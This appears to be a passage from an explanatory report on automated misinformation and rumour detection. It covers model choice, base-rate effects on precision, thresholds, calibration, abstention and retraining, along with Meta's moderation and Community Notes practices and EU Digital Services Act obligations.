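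Tone may be useless for detecting fake news when a language model has written both the true and the false stories. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection*, use word probabilities instead. They instruct a language model to produce fake news and measure how likely it would have been to write each word of a given article. Fake articles tend to get higher probabilities than real ones. In a dataset of machine-written celebrity news, the difference was statistically significant for 55% of 4,084 pairs of articles, and for 72% when the researchers used only the most informative sentences. A detector that relied on this signal would have little evidence for telling the remaining pairs apart.

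### Speed, cost and the choice of model

Encoders are far faster than large generative models. Patel, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Detection using Large Language Models with Explainability*, fine-tuned DistilBERT and RoBERTa on a mixture of COVID-19 posts and celebrity news, and both had an F1 of 0.88. DistilBERT took about 14 milliseconds per item, or about six million items a day on one machine. They give about 31 milliseconds for RoBERTa but also write that they had yet to measure its speed, so that figure may be an estimate.

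At the speed Lee and colleagues measured, RoBERTa would label a million comments in about two hours on one graphics processor. The commercial models they tested cost $0.18 to $3.11 per 1,000 comments for two rounds of labelling, so one round for a million comments would cost roughly $90 to $1,600. The nine to twelve seconds per comment include network delays, and parallel requests shorten the total time. With 100 requests at once, the graph method that uses DeepSeek-V3 processed 5,447 PHEME conversations in 40 to 50 minutes for $5 to $10. A study or a newsroom could afford these prices, but screening a whole platform would be expensive.

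A small encoder is still the better choice for rumour detection and for sorting replies when there are at least several hundred labelled posts and the new posts resemble them. It learns how the annotators used the labels, which prompted models often get wrong. A fine-tuned generative model is not always more accurate. On the original PolitiFact articles, the fine-tuned Llama model and SheepDog, which uses RoBERTa, both scored 89.9. On COVID-19 tweets, Arif and colleagues found GPT-2 only 0.2 points ahead of their best combination of encoders. *Enhancing Rumor Detection Methods with Propagation Structure Infused Language Model* also tried the generative models LLaMA 2 and Baichuan2 as the text component of existing rumour detectors, and suggests that such detectors are not very sensitive to the choice of text component.

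Generative models are the better option when labels are scarce, when the label definition changes often, or when a verdict requires comparing a claim with several documents. A fine-tuned encoder gives poor verdicts on unseen events, and in PHEMEPlus it reached a macro F1 of only 42 even with retrieved evidence. None of the comparisons here includes the strongest generative models of late 2026, so generative models may already have a larger lead in verification, and encoders a smaller lead in rumour detection, than in these figures.

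The two types can also be combined. L-Defense, one system in the graph-enhanced study, uses a large model to write arguments about a claim and a fine-tuned small language model to classify the claim. It outperformed a fine-tuned LLaMA 2 that did the whole task alone.

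## Using a detector on live posts

Half the posts in the true-or-false version of Twitter16 are false. False posts are much rarer on a live platform, so a detector has far more ordinary posts to flag by mistake. A detector that is 88% accurate on a balanced benchmark may be wrong about nine in ten of the live posts it flags.

### When false posts are rare

If 1% of a million posts are false, a detector that is right on 88% of the false posts and 88% of the others will catch 8,800 of the 10,000 false posts. It will also wrongly flag 12% of the other 990,000 posts, or 118,800. Only 8,800 of its 127,600 flags, about 7%, will be correct.

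If 10,000 of a million posts are false, a detector that is right 75% of the time on each class catches 7,500 of them and wrongly flags 247,500 others, so about 3% of its flags are correct. That is roughly BERT's level at detecting rumours in later PHEME posts. A detector of false claims would probably do worse, since models that judged truth did little better than guessing on new events. With guessing, 1% of the flags would be correct.

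In general:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

π is the prevalence (the share of posts that are false), r is the recall, and f is the share of other posts that the detector wrongly flags. At a prevalence of 10%, the 88% detector makes 88,000 correct flags and 108,000 wrong ones per million posts, so 45% of its flags are correct. For the 75% detector, 25% are correct.

Rarity also spoils attempts to measure prevalence by counting flags. In the first example the detector flags 12.8% of posts, although only 1% are false. Analysts can correct for this if they know the error rates:

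prevalence = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

That gives (0.1276 − 0.12) / (0.88 − 0.12), or 1%. But if f is really 11% and the analyst still assumes 12%, the estimate is −0.3%, which is impossible. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) calls this the low base-rate problem, in which small classification errors have a large effect on the estimate when false posts are rare.

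### How common false posts are

The best recent estimates come from professional fact-checkers. For Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), a consortium collected 3.3 million posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain about the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Fact-checkers labelled a sample of 500 posts per platform in each country, drawn with probability proportional to views.

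The last two columns below apply the precision formula to these estimates:

| Platform | False or misleading (95% interval) | Correct flags, 88% detector | Correct flags, 75% detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 1.0% (0.5–1.5) | 7% | 3% |
| Instagram | 7.7% (6.5–9.2) | 38% | 20% |
| X | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) | 47% | 26% |
| YouTube | 12.3% (10.6–13.9) | 51% | 30% |
| Facebook | 14.9% (13.2–16.8) | 56% | 34% |
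| TikTok | 25.0% (22.6–27.5) | 71% | 50% |

These are shares of posts on selected topics, not of all posts. On most platforms the team searched for about 100 keywords per language, half of them neutral and half ambiguous or typical of false claims, and left out entertainment and sport. If posts on these topics made up a tenth of what people see on X, and nothing else there were false, the overall prevalence would be about 1%. Amarasinghe and colleagues, who analysed the project's data from spring 2025, found that the choice of keywords could add more uncertainty than the sampling itself.

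A detector does better if another program first filters posts down to topics where false claims are common. Science Feedback's team used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, for this filtering and left fact-checkers to judge whether the posts were true. On TikTok and YouTube, a text-only detector would also need a transcript of each video.

### Setting the threshold

A fine-tuned encoder gives each post a probability of being false, and the usual rule is to flag posts above 0.5. With a higher threshold, the detector flags fewer posts and a larger share of the flags are correct, but it misses more false posts. The table shows this trade-off for a million posts, 10,000 of them false. As a simplification, it assumes that the scores of false posts and of other posts follow two bell curves of equal width.

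| Detector | Other posts wrongly flagged | False posts caught | Wrong flags | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 12% | 8,800 | 118,800 | 7% |
| 88% | 1% | 5,100 | 9,900 | 34% |
| 88% | 0.1% | 2,300 | 990 | 70% |
| 75% | 25% | 7,500 | 247,500 | 3% |
| 75% | 1% | 1,600 | 9,900 | 14% |
| 75% | 0.1% | 400 | 990 | 29% |

The benchmarks are too small to show whether a detector can reach a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A PHEME test set of 1,160 posts has about 770 non-rumours, so a detector with that rate would wrongly flag fewer than one of them on average. If a detector raises no false alarms on n non-rumours, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 non-rumours with no false alarms.

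The probabilities themselves also need correcting, because a model trained on balanced data has learned to expect that half of all posts are false. The correction works on odds, p / (1 − p):

live odds = model's odds × (odds of a false post in live data / odds of a false post in training data)

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of true and false posts gives a post a 90% probability of being false, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of live posts are false, the corrected odds are 9 × (1/99), or about 0.09, which is a probability of about 8%. The model's figure must be above 99% for the post to be more likely false than true. This correction assumes that the share of false posts differs between training and live use, but that true and false posts each keep the same characteristics, which is doubtful when topics change.

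Whoever runs the detector still has to decide how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a wrong flag does C₁ of harm and a missed false post does C₂, a post is worth flagging when its corrected probability of being false exceeds C₁ / (C₁ + C₂). If a wrong flag is nine times as harmful as a miss, the threshold is 0.9, and the uncorrected output of the model trained on balanced data would have to be about 0.999.

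Neural networks often report such extreme confidence without justification. Kochkina and Liakata tested a recurrent network that reads a tweet and its replies, grouping its answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 65 percentage points on PHEME (with one event left out at a time), 27 on Twitter15 and 19 on Twitter16. Replacing each confidence with the accuracy of similar answers on held-out data cut the gaps to 17, 6 and 16 points. A gap of 16 points is still too large to support a confidence threshold of 0.9 or more.

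### Ranking posts for human checkers

Ranking posts avoids much of this difficulty. Fact-checkers read the posts with the highest scores first and stop when they run out of time, so nobody has to choose a threshold. Correcting for prevalence is also unnecessary, because it doesn't change the order of the posts.

A weak detector can still help fact-checkers when false posts are rare. If 1% of posts are false, a checker would find about 10 false posts among 1,000 drawn at random, about 29 among 1,000 flagged by the 75% detector, and about 69 among 1,000 flagged by the 88% detector. The 88% detector is wrong on 93% of its flags, so it should not demote posts by itself, but it can help a checker find nearly seven times as many false posts per hour.

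The ranking can also account for reach, for example by multiplying the probability by a post's expected views. A queue sorted by probability alone would put an obscure post above a slightly less suspicious one that millions will see. Science Feedback found that accounts on X that repeatedly posted false claims got about ten times as much engagement per post as credible accounts with similar followings.

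### Letting the model abstain

Another option is to let the model answer only when it is fairly sure. Kochkina and Liakata estimated uncertainty in two main ways. For data uncertainty, they gave the network an extra output that learns how noisy each input is. For model uncertainty, they ran the network many times with random connections switched off and counted how often the runs disagreed:

variation ratio = 1 − (runs giving the most common answer / all runs)

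They then set aside the conversations with the highest uncertainty and calculated accuracy on the rest. The last column shows the result when they set aside half of each event or test fold separately:

| Dataset and measure | All answered | A fifth set aside | Half set aside | Half of each event or fold set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME (2,410 conversations), data uncertainty | 38.5% | 42.7% | 52.8% | 38.6% |
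| Twitter15 (1,374), variation ratio | 59.1% | 65.7% | 82.1% | 75.3% |
| Twitter16 (735), variation ratio | 78.8% | 86.9% | 95.7% | 95.4% |

Using uncertainty scores to set aside conversations raised accuracy on Twitter15 by 23 points but left 687 conversations without an answer. On PHEME, it raised accuracy by 14 points and left 1,205 without an answer. Setting aside conversations at random brought no consistent gain, so the scores are informative. However, the gain on PHEME disappeared when the same share of conversations was set aside from each event.

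The gain on PHEME therefore probably came from dropping most of the events on which the network did badly. Each event had its own network, and the uncertainty scores of different networks may not be on the same scale. A live system has only one network, so it may not achieve the same gain.

Within events, abstaining helped most where the network was already fairly accurate. Kochkina and Liakata kept the half of each event's predictions with the lowest variation ratio, meaning the network's most confident predictions. Accuracy rose from 58.8% to 67.4% on the Sydney siege but fell from 6.2% to 1.4% on Ferguson, or about two correct out of 142. Abstention is most needed in cases like Ferguson, where the network is confident but wrong.

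Leaving out posts also affects the classes unevenly. In all three datasets, the network was less uncertain about true rumours than about false or unverified ones. Kochkina and Liakata also trained a second classifier to decide which predictions to reject. On PHEME, rejecting 1,057 conversations this way raised accuracy from 27.8% to 39.9%, but recognition of the smaller classes got worse and macro F1 fell from 22.5 to 19.6.

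If a detector abstains on half of one million posts on a platform, it leaves 500,000 without an answer. That is far more than people can check, so in practice most of those posts would be left alone.

### Verdicts before the replies arrive

Early detection means classifying a post soon after it appears, when it has few or no replies. Researchers test it by cutting off each conversation at a set point, such as ten minutes or five replies, and scoring the model on the part before the cutoff. The cutoff matters because later replies may already debunk the claim, as Mu and colleagues found on Weibo.

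Kochkina and Liakata replayed conversations one tweet at a time, starting from the source post. The network's prediction changed in only 5 to 20% of them, so most predictions depended on the source post. For one true PHEME rumour, the prediction was correct early on but switched to "false" as the discussion continued. Using only the prediction made at the point of lowest uncertainty raised accuracy on PHEME only slightly, from 38.5% to at most 39.8%.

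In the first minutes after a claim appears, "unverified" may be the only correct verdict, so detecting rumours is more useful at that stage than predicting whether they are true. Kochkina and Liakata note that words such as "may" and "possible" often occur in PHEME's unverified rumours. The detector can usefully add these posts to a fact-checker's queue, so that someone can check them, for example by phoning the county engineer.

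### Retraining as topics change

The vocabulary a detector learns soon becomes outdated. Mu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 6,068 Chinese posts from 2016 to 2020. Its accuracy was 92.0% on a random split, 73.8% when trained on the oldest posts and tested on the newest, and 89.8% when trained on the newest and tested on the oldest. Mu and colleagues take such results to mean that models learn recurring rumours. The order matters because new posts often repeat old claims, but old posts can't contain claims that hadn't yet appeared.

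Retraining should add recent posts and keep the old ones. Health claims made up 43% of the false posts in Science Feedback's sample, and the most common narrative was that diet or natural remedies can treat major diseases. Such claims probably change slowly, while claims about a war or an election go out of date much sooner.

Labelling new posts takes the most work in retraining. Fact-checkers publish verdicts only after investigating, and only for the posts they chose. If those posts came from the detector's own queue, the next version gets no examples of the kinds of false post that the current one misses. A random sample of unflagged posts can supply these examples, but at 1% prevalence 1,000 posts contain only about ten false ones. Kochkina and Liakata suggest labelling the posts about which the model is most uncertain. This reduces the number of labels needed, but it would not have found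 the mistakes that the model made with high confidence on the Ferguson posts.

Before a new version replaces the old one, it needs to be tested on posts written after its training data ends. Mu and colleagues also recommend a score that leaves out test posts resembling the training data, so that good results on old rumours still in circulation don't hide failures on new ones.

### How Meta uses automatic detection

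Meta has given one of the clearest public descriptions of automatic detection on a large platform. In early 2025, when it was about to end its fact-checking programme in the United States, it described how the programme worked elsewhere. Meta used technology to find likely misinformation from signals such as users' reports and comments that expressed disbelief. Independent fact-checkers reviewed posts, including some they found themselves, and rated them with labels such as "False", "Altered" or "Partly False". The company had more than 90 partner organisations working in over 60 languages.

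Meta uses automatic detection in three ways. It suggests posts to fact-checkers, and it may push a suspected post lower in people's feeds before anyone has reviewed it. After fact-checkers rate a post, it finds identical and nearly identical copies and adds the same notice to them. Meta generally doesn't extend the notice to posts that make a similar claim in other words, because a small change of wording can make a false claim true. The encoders in the earlier experiments had trouble telling such claims apart.

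Advertisements get stricter treatment. Meta's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025 describes an automatic 24-hour hold on new ads while software and human reviewers check them. For Europe, the report's summary lists over 6 million ads removed under the company's misinformation policy, while its detailed table lists over 250,000 removed for harmful health misinformation, inauthentic behaviour and interference with voting or the census. The two counts may cover different policies, and neither shows how many removals were mistakes.

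### What a wrong flag costs

Many rumours turn out to be true, so even an accurate rumour detector would often delay true posts if it pushed suspected rumours down the feed until a checker could look at them. For example, if the first person to see a crack in a dam posted a warning, and the detector pushed it down the feed until a checker restored it six hours later, the warning would come too late.

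The damage can last longer for accounts that post regularly, because under Meta's rules, accounts that repeatedly share content rated "False" or "Altered" may lose reach, recommendations and the right to earn money from their posts. These penalties depend on fact-checkers' ratings, which protects people from a detector's mistakes unless it wrongly identifies a post as a copy of rated content. EFF (2025), a US digital-rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many moderation mistakes, and pointed to reports that some of these mistakes had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content.

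Meta said that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct in the third quarter of 2025, according to Social Media Today. It also said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. This error rate is much lower because it is a share of everything posted, and Meta removed less than 1% of that. With hundreds of billions of items per quarter, 0.1% would still be hundreds of millions. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta reported that a bug had briefly more than doubled the number of wrong removals late in 2025. All these figures cover every kind of rule violation, so they don't show how well Meta detects false claims.

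### Notes written by users

In the United States, Meta replaced fact-checkers' labels with Community Notes in 2025, following X. Users write short corrections, and a note appears only if contributors who normally disagree with each other rate it helpful. This rule filters out partisan notes, but also most others. Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* (2025) reports that by September 2025 contributors had written over 15,000 notes and Meta had published 6% of them, or roughly 900.

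A year later the company counted more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, treats the 50,000 as published notes, which would be one for every 28 contributors. He says X publishes around 10% of notes.

Community Notes appear on few posts known to be false. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, checked posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025. On Instagram, 3.0% of them carried a note, against 20.5% on X. Meta replies that notes now appear on twice as many posts a day as fact-checkers' labels used to. Both can be true if contributors and fact-checkers cover different claims. In that case, published notes would also be a skewed source of training labels, with few examples of the claims people disagree about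 most.

In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries. *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (Buenos Aires Times, 2026) describes the test as a step toward replacing fact-checkers there. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, urged the company not to treat notes as a direct replacement, partly because notes often rely on published fact-checks. In an earlier opinion, the Board advised against notes in countries with a history of coordinated disinformation networks, where organised groups could fake agreement between independent users.

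### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create for public debate and elections. It does not require any platform to run a detector, and it rules out any general duty to monitor what users post. Platforms that moderate automatically must publish indicators of accuracy and possible error rates. They must also give users a reason when they remove or demote a post for breaking the law or their own rules, and they can't leave complaints entirely to software.

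The Code of Conduct on Disinformation adds more specific promises, such as working with fact-checkers and cutting off advertising income from disinformation. Joining is voluntary, but since 1 July 2025 the European Commission has treated the Code as a benchmark for compliance with the Act, so a company that signs up and does little now risks more. EFCSN's *Report September 2025* (2025), from the European network of fact-checkers, complains that platforms have withdrawn from key commitments and that Google has stopped showing fact-checks in search results.

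There is little published evidence on whether the promises work. Desmarais (2025) reports in *Big Tech isn't doing enough to fight disinformation, EDMO says* that the European Digital Media Observatory found Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok were doing too little in the first half of 2024. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an analysis that found no outcome measure for 68% of the actions listed in platforms' transparency reports.

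Outside researchers could fill part of the gap by using random samples of posts to estimate how common false claims are and how many a platform misses. Science Feedback asked all six platforms for such samples under the Act's data-access rules, but only LinkedIn supplied one.
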